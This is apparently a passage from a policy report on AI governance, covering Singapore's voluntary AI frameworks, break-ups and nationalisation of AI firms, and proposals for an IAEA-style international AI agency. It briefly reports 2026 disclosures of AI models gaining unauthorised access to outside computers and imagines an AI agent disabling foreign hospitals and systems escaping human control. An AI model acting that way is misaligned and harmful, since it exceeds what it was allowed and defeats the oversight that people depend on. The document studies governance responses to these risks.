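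Governments could instead break up the largest companies, on the reasoning that they have become too big to regulate. When Chesterman wrote, American authorities were suing Google, Apple and Amazon, and had failed against Microsoft and Meta. Only China had succeeded. Its campaign of 2020 to 2023 wiped trillions of dollars off share values and split Alibaba into six entities. He thinks the US and the EU might not accept such losses. Smaller companies would be easier to regulate, but a break-up could also leave more developers racing one another, each less able to slow down.

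The most drastic remedy is nationalisation. The East India Company once controlled half of global trade and had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Parliament dissolved it and transferred its territories and troops to the Crown. Chesterman can imagine states taking over AI companies if the companies' systems became essential to national security and ordinary oversight failed, but he sees no willingness to do so now. Britain acted only after a revolt, which fits his fear that governments will wait for a disaster. Break-ups and nationalisation also wouldn't help a country whose people mostly use AI built by foreign companies.

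### Singapore's frameworks, tests and laws

Singapore is such a country, and it has no general AI law. Harjani (2025), in *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?*, describes a system of existing laws supplemented by voluntary guidelines. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the digital sector, launched the Model AI Governance Framework in 2019 to guide companies that deploy AI. A companion for generative AI followed in May 2024. On 22 January 2026 the government launched a third version for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some independence. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025), in *Governing intelligence*, call this approach "quasi-regulation", in which a government uses soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards, to influence businesses without formally regulating them.

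Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises the four parts of the agentic framework. Suppose a retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The retailer should first assess and limit the risks, for instance by letting the agent see order records but not full card details and capping what it can pay out. It should make named people accountable and require one of them to approve unusual refunds. It should use technical controls, such as testing the agent before launch and monitoring it afterwards. Finally, it should help users act responsibly, for example by telling customers what the agent can do and training staff to question its decisions.

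The framework carries no penalty if the retailer does none of this. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would turn it from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). In July another MP, Alex Yeo, asked MDDI what risk thresholds would justify regulation, since the government promises in its updated national AI strategy to "regulate or legislate where necessary and effective". The government has named factors rather than thresholds. In a later reply about chatbots and sensitive uses of AI, MDDI listed these factors as how a company deploys the technology, the harm it may cause and how well existing measures work.

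The general law would still apply to the retailer. If its agent leaked customers' details, the retailer could be breaching the Personal Data Protection Act, and a customer who lost money could sue in contract or tort. But Allen and colleagues point out that Singapore has no product liability laws. Chesterman's confidence in existing law rests partly on product liability, which can spare a victim from having to prove carelessness. Someone injured by a faulty AI product in Singapore may therefore have a harder case to prove than his general account suggests.

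Singapore has put much of its effort into testing. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, is a voluntary toolkit that assesses a system against 11 principles, with software tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. Project Moonshot, released in 2024, runs large language models through benchmarks and helps testers attack them to find weaknesses. When an MP asked in February 2026 how the government would audit models against its framework, MDDI (2026) began its reply by saying testing standards were still developing. In October IMDA introduced a guide to testing agents and a scheme to accredit firms that test AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation would help customers judge whether a test was competent, but it does not oblige any company to have its systems tested.

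Guidance comes closest to an obligation in finance. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all types of AI. Institutions should assign clear responsibility for AI risks and manage them throughout a system's life, in proportion to the risk. They are also accountable for AI from outside suppliers, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027 and those on life-cycle controls a year later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Breaching MAS guidelines is not an offence, but banks have to deal with MAS continually, and it can take a poor record into account when it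 assesses a bank's risk.

Some binding laws do apply to AI. The Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 makes it illegal, during an election period, to publish digitally made or altered content that realistically but falsely shows a candidate saying or doing something. Officials can order its removal, and a social media company that refuses faces a fine of up to S$1 million. The Road Traffic Act and the Health Products Act cover particular uses of AI, and interfering with a driverless car trial has been an offence since 2017. Singapore is therefore willing to legislate once it has identified a specific harm.

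### The case for the light touch and the case against

At Davos in 2025, Gan Kim Yong, Singapore's deputy prime minister, defended a "very light touch in terms of regulation" as a way to stay flexible while the technology changes. Allen and colleagues add that AI is hard to define precisely enough for a statute, and that officials who develop guidance with companies learn what a workable rule would look like. Singapore's government can also legislate quickly if it has to, so waiting is less risky than it would be for a country with a slow or divided legislature. The approach has given Singapore some influence abroad, notably on the regional AI guide that the Association of Southeast Asian Nations adopted in 2024.

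Harjani doubts that this will be enough. He worries that Singapore will find it harder to stay open to both American and Chinese technology as the two systems close off from each other. He also worries that AI could widen inequality and eliminate jobs at home. DBS, the country's largest bank, announced in February 2025 that it would cut about 4,000 temporary and contract roles over three years. His third concern, which bears most directly on voluntary rules, is that discussion of AI governance has concentrated on accidental harms such as bias and neglected deliberate attacks and misuse. Someone trying to fool a face-recognition gate will not follow a code of conduct, so protection depends on whether the gate's operator has paid for defences that no law specifically requires.

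The director of Singapore Management University's Centre for Digital Law, where Allen and colleagues work, went further in *A Difficult Act to Maintain* (2025), a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The director argues that the light touch is itself a political and economic choice, one that attracts capital and technology instead of governing them. The director also rejects the idea that innovation needs protection from the state, since decades of public investment built the AI industry, and suggests that Singapore may need to harden its rules sector by sector, which is roughly what MAS has begun to do.

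Official policy has moved somewhat in this direction. In September 2026 Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wrote that AI would eventually need arrangements like those of civil aviation, which has thousands of standards and regulations. By October the government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). In November a minister responding to an MP's motion on national digital identity infrastructure told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry and other countries to develop safeguards and standards for AI agents, as reported in AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026).

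Chesterman holds a post in Singapore's national AI programme, but the policy is the government's, not his. In *From Ethics to Law* he only lists the Model Framework among the "softer norms" that governments adopted while they were slow to pass laws. His general position supports much of what Singapore does. He too relies on existing law for most uses, favours sandboxes and sees merit in waiting while officials learn. But he wants some duties, including disclosure and traceability, to be compulsory, whereas the government's transparency guidelines for chatbots are voluntary. He would also add two proposals from his book, an ombudsperson and limits on delegating public decisions.

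The disagreement is about whether companies change their behaviour because of rules they are free to ignore. Chesterman cites the legal scholar Tim Wu, who suggested that regulators of fast-changing industries issue "threats", informal requests backed by the prospect of formal rules. On that theory, voluntary rules have a good chance of working in Singapore, because companies there know that the government can legislate quickly. Rules that fail in Singapore are therefore unlikely to work where the threat is weaker, and other countries may not be able to repeat any success Singapore has.

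Evidence from the leading AI developers is discouraging. Chesterman observes that companies cut or sidelined safety teams in the same years that principles multiplied. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and the board was replaced. Singapore's frameworks, however, are mainly for companies that use AI, and a retailer or hospital may have more to fear from a public failure than from a delayed launch. Privacy is a more hopeful precedent, although companies that advertised their data protection also had to comply with statutes.

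Counting the companies that use AI Verify would not show whether guidance changes what they do, because companies that volunteer for testing would probably have tested anyway. A better measure would be whether companies that receive guidance to fix faults, delay launches or restrict agents do so more often than similar companies that receive none. The MAS guidelines allow a rough version of that comparison, because from October 2027 banks will be using AI agents under supervision while retailers use similar agents under a voluntary framework. Banks were more cautious to begin with, so researchers would need to record how both groups behave before the guidelines take effect.

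## An international agency for AI

A country with good AI rules can still suffer harm from a system run abroad, and may never find out who runs it. Chesterman therefore wants states to agree on a few prohibitions and to create an agency that would help enforce them. In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, Chesterman calls it the International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA) and models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

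### How the IAEA works

In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed that an international organisation should control all atomic power, from the raw materials to the power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted and rejected the plan. President Eisenhower proposed a different one in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in 1953. Countries with nuclear technology would share it for use in energy, medicine and agriculture, and recipients would give up seeking the bomb. The IAEA began work on that basis in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons, the other members agreed to forgo them, and the IAEA became responsible for checking compliance.

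IAEA inspectors rely on physical evidence. A country declares its nuclear material, and they visit its reactors and other plants to check that none is missing. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium also leave traces that inspectors can detect in tiny amounts, as Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, and these traces can expose secret work. If the IAEA's board finds a violation, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, counts 182 states with comprehensive inspection agreements. The IAEA does this work with only about 2,500 staff. It did little to restrain the nuclear powers themselves, although they had promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and its official history describes it as "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold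 War arms race.

### The agency Chesterman proposed in 2021

International law already makes states responsible for some harm that AI systems cause. A state is responsible for the acts of anyone who exercises its governmental authority, even if that person exceeds instructions. Chesterman thinks this rule covers an AI system that a government agency uses, even when the system goes beyond what its operators intended. The rule does not cover a private company's system, for which the state owes other countries only due diligence, meaning reasonable efforts to prevent the harm, and a warning if the harm occurs.

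Suppose a company's AI agent disables hospitals in a neighbouring country. If the company's home state had taken reasonable precautions, it would owe the neighbour a warning but no compensation. The rule for satellites is stricter. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches an object into space must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if no one was careless. States have no such treaty for AI, and if nobody can tell whose agent attacked the hospitals, the neighbour would not know which state to blame.

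The IAIA would start from a bargain like Eisenhower's. In a book excerpt published in Cosmos, an Australian science magazine, Chesterman describes leading countries such as the United States and China sharing AI technology globally. In exchange, countries would promise not to build lethal autonomous weapons and to guard against systems that nobody can control. He expects the bargain to appeal to the leading countries because their lead will not last and they too would be in danger if every army had such weapons. But governments controlled most nuclear technology in the 1950s, whereas companies own most advanced AI. Washington would have to buy that technology or compel the companies to share it, and Chesterman does not explain how it would do either.

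The agency's authority would centre on three red lines. One is against weapons that kill without "meaningful human control". States have given up military advantages before, renouncing chemical, biological and blinding weapons on the understanding that their opponents would do the same. In 2025 they were still discussing autonomous weapons, by then in New York as well as Geneva, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Another is against AI that nobody can control or contain. Chesterman saw no immediate danger of this in 2021, so he suggested that states accept the principle and periodically review whether to restrict research.

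The remaining red line is against systems that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. As a remedy, an AI system could carry a digital signature in its code, and removing it would be illegal. Chesterman compares this to an aircraft's transponder, which lets controllers identify whose plane it is. He rejects a global register because it might have to list every computer program.

The IAIA would also set safety standards, giving priority to human control and transparency. It would act as a clearinghouse for information about rogue systems, as the IAEA has done since 1995 for missing nuclear material. It would also receive warnings of emergencies that might cross borders, though Chesterman does not expect states to be forthcoming. The Soviet Union at first kept quiet about the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and states adopted a treaty requiring them to report nuclear accidents only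 after it.

Chesterman again draws on the IAEA for the IAIA's structure. At the IAEA, a board of some member states supervises the agency's work and meets five times a year, while the full membership meets once a year. Scientists, companies and activists would have some part in the IAIA, but its power would come from states. States would enforce the rules at home, and the Security Council could intervene if an AI emergency threatened international peace.

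If the agent that attacked the hospitals carried a signature, the injured country could report it to the IAIA, which would warn other states and help identify the company. The company's home state would then be expected to stop the agent and punish those responsible. If it refused, the Security Council could impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members could veto them. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI companies, so enforcement would be weakest in the countries where it mattered most. A competent criminal would also remove the signature, and the agency would then have to rely on forensic work, which might fail.

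Chesterman considered less ambitious models and thought they would achieve too little. The lawyer Jacob Turner had suggested ICANN, the non-profit organisation that manages internet domain names and gives governments, companies and engineers a say. Chesterman replied that ICANN coordinates one technical system, and AI needs more than coordination. In 2018 Canada and France proposed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science but does not regulate. The proposal became the Global Partnership on AI, with a secretariat at the OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Chesterman suspected that its founders wanted to exclude China. He complained that all such proposals lacked both "normative teeth" and the ambition to include every country.

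### What inspectors could inspect

Afina and Lewis argue that nuclear inspection works because a bomb requires special materials, which inspectors can find and count. AI is mostly software. Training a powerful model may take a supercomputer, but once a developer publishes the model, anyone can copy it without leaving a trace comparable to uranium. They conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI.

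Chesterman had already conceded most of this in 2021, when he wrote that nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons would probably be neither. He still thought the IAEA was a useful model for a political bargain. But that bargain depends on inspections. A country gives up a weapon if it can be reasonably sure that its rivals have done so too. If nobody can check, his proposed ban on autonomous weapons lacks the reciprocity it relies on.

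Computer chips are the best candidate for an AI equivalent of uranium. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, describes an agency with access to the supply chain for computing power. It would know where the biggest data centres are and could inspect them for missing chips. This might help to police the development of the largest models, which need many chips in one place. It would do much less to control small drones that select their own targets. Counting chips also does not reveal what they are computing. Inspectors would need access to the company's work to learn that, and this work is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

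Inspection has limits even for uranium. Akash Wasil's analysis of Iran, Syria and Russia for the legal site Lawfare, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, found both strengths and significant weaknesses in the IAEA model. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly revealed the enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. In 2011 the IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council over a suspected secret reactor, which Israel had bombed four years earlier, and the Council did nothing. Brundage concludes from Iran's case that an IAEA for AI would not be enough to prevent international crises. Imperfect inspections can still deter many states from cheating, and even Afina and Lewis, who oppose the analogy, call the IAEA's inspections "extraordinarily successful" except in Iraq in the late 1980s.

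Ian Stewart raised a more political objection in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). He argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of, and that nobody had shown how AI might destroy the world. Chesterman agrees about the politics. When Eisenhower spoke in 1953, people were still living with the effects of the bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while AI had provided no "comparably visceral evidence of its destructive power". The evidence of danger has grown since Stewart wrote, notably with the 2026 disclosures that AI models had gained unauthorised access to outside computers, but none of it is comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima.

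Chesterman himself later raised the problem that companies lead the development of AI but seldom have a seat in intergovernmental organisations. In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, his essay for Just Security, he saw two solutions, to "broaden the table or shrink the companies". *Silicon Sovereigns* cites the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, as an example of how little the present arrangement achieves. The resolution is not binding even on states, and it merely "encourages" companies to obey the law.

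Many critics of the nuclear model would prefer several institutions to one. Afina and Lewis suggest national regulators that approve AI products in stages, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines, alongside an international body modelled on the climate panel. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, warns that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, predicted a patchwork of overlapping bodies. Much of this patchwork already exists, which is an advantage, but a developer or a state can favour whichever body has the loosest requirements, and no single body has to take charge in an emergency.

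### The smaller agency of 2026

The UN's advisory body considered an agency in 2024 and did not recommend one. It found that the case for an organisation with verification and enforcement powers "has not been made thus far", and that governments had little interest in paying for one. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small office in the UN Secretariat. It also named developments that might justify an agency later, including uncontrollable or untraceable AI systems and signs of superintelligence.

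The first two closely match Chesterman's red lines, but the overlap is not independent support for his proposal. Although he was not a member of the body, he discloses in *Silicon Sovereigns* that he was its principal researcher when it drafted the report. The refusal to recommend an agency is more significant because the body had access to his arguments.

In January 2026 Chesterman wrote in *Silicon Sovereigns* that there was "no appetite for anything remotely as elaborate" as the IAEA. He cited the advisory body's finding and noted that the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, did not mention an agency. Six months later he again called for one in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026), which appeared on the day the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva. His co-author Wendy Hall, a computer scientist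 at the University of Southampton, had been a member of the advisory body.

The two positions are compatible, because the new IAIA is much less elaborate. It would maintain a shared body of evidence about AI, support common standards for testing models and reporting incidents, help governments build the capacity to regulate, and provide a trusted place to exchange information about the most serious risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society groups and "responsible companies" could start it without a universal treaty. Chesterman and Hall call the United States and China "indispensable in the long run" but would not delay the agency's launch for them. They look instead to countries such as Britain, France, India, Japan and Singapore.

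By the standard Chesterman set in 2021, this agency would have little power to enforce rules. It keeps the standards and the exchange of information from his original design but drops the red lines and the role for the Security Council. It would still try to spread the benefits of AI, but would not ask countries to renounce anything in return. Its membership would not be universal at first. Chesterman had criticised the Global Partnership on AI for leaving China out, but his own coalition might begin without China or the United States, although it would be open to both.

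A modest agency can acquire powers later, as the IAEA did, which is some defence of Chesterman's proposal. The IAEA began more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and states turned some of its soft guidance into binding rules only after Chernobyl. But it had both superpowers as members from the start.

A more promising precedent for a coalition is the Financial Action Task Force, which the UN advisory body describes in its report. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty. Its members review one another's laws, and countries that fall short damage their reputations. This suggests that Chesterman drew too sharp a line in 2021 between bodies with enforcement powers and informal ones. However, the G7 included the United States and several other major financial centres, so other countries had good reason to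 care about their standing with it. An AI coalition of middle powers would need another source of leverage, probably access to its markets. A developer could leave Singapore fairly easily, but would find it much harder to leave Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan at once. If those countries admitted only models that had passed a common test, developers would have a strong reason to meet the agency's standards. Chesterman and Hall do not propose such a restriction.

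### Geneva, Paris and Shenzhen

The UN has since set up the panel and the dialogue. The 40-member scientific panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, covering subjects from health to security, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment July to August 2026* (2026). Because the UN already gathers evidence on AI and national AI institutes work together on testing, the case for a new agency rests more on what poorer countries lack. Chesterman and Hall want it to give the existing efforts a permanent institution and make sure expertise is not confined to wealthy states.

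Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended the Geneva dialogue on 6 and 7 July, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) reports. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* likewise found corporate leaders "sitting at the table", which partly answers Chesterman's worry about their exclusion, though attending a meeting commits a company to nothing. Agreement among governments is harder. Philippe Metzger, who heads an international standards organisation, described a more fragmented world in which consensus is harder to reach, in Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI?*

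In July 2025, China became the first major power to propose a dedicated AI institution, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog. Brookings describes a Chinese ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. These plans show more interest in an institution than Chesterman found in January, but they could also lead to two rival agencies.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In 2023 he had backed the idea of an AI watchdog like the IAEA. His new deadline gives governments no new reason to agree.

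The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is the closest thing so far to the coalition that Chesterman and Hall want. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". But they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A coalition can evidently bring in some leading American companies without their government, but it has not yet persuaded them to accept an obligation that they could not easily avoid by interpreting it loosely.

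Meanwhile, the United States and China have begun to talk directly. After a summit in September, Washington announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). These subjects are close to Chesterman's red line on weapons and his system of emergency warnings. If the two powers can settle these matters themselves, they have less need of an agency. Other countries would then have no say in the rules and no way to check whether either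 side followed them.

### Whether a crisis has to come first

In a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that durable global rules may emerge only from a crisis, when governments stand to lose more from inaction than from cooperation. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so it gains little from a treaty that constrains them. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Other countries worry about losing access to the technology if they press for strict rules. Regulators are also short of money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which the paper says is less than the major laboratories spend in a week.

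Chesterman and Hall reply that the first crisis might be a cyberattack, a financial shock or a biological incident, and that a world which waits for it "will already have failed". Their argument is about what governments ought to do, so it does not refute the Chatham House forecast. Chesterman himself predicted in 2021 that if states had not agreed before the first AI emergency to report such emergencies, they would probably agree soon after it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend preparing for a crisis and devote a chapter to how. Both sides could support a modest agency now, but they disagree about whether it could obtain binding commitments before a disaster.

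Scientists have sometimes accepted limits on their research without an international agency. In 1975 more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss gene-splicing, whose dangers were still uncertain. They agreed to defer the riskiest experiments, and many countries soon wrote the meeting's guidelines into law or made them a condition of funding. But almost all of those biologists worked for public institutions, and most of the world's leading researchers in the field could attend one conference. Chesterman doubts that a similar meeting could restrain today's AI developers, who are far more numerous and compete with one another.

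A crisis does not guarantee cooperation either. Covid-19 struck every country, and the World Health Organization already existed to coordinate the response, but governments still put national interests first. An AI emergency could divide them further, particularly if nobody could trace the system responsible and the United States and China suspected each other.
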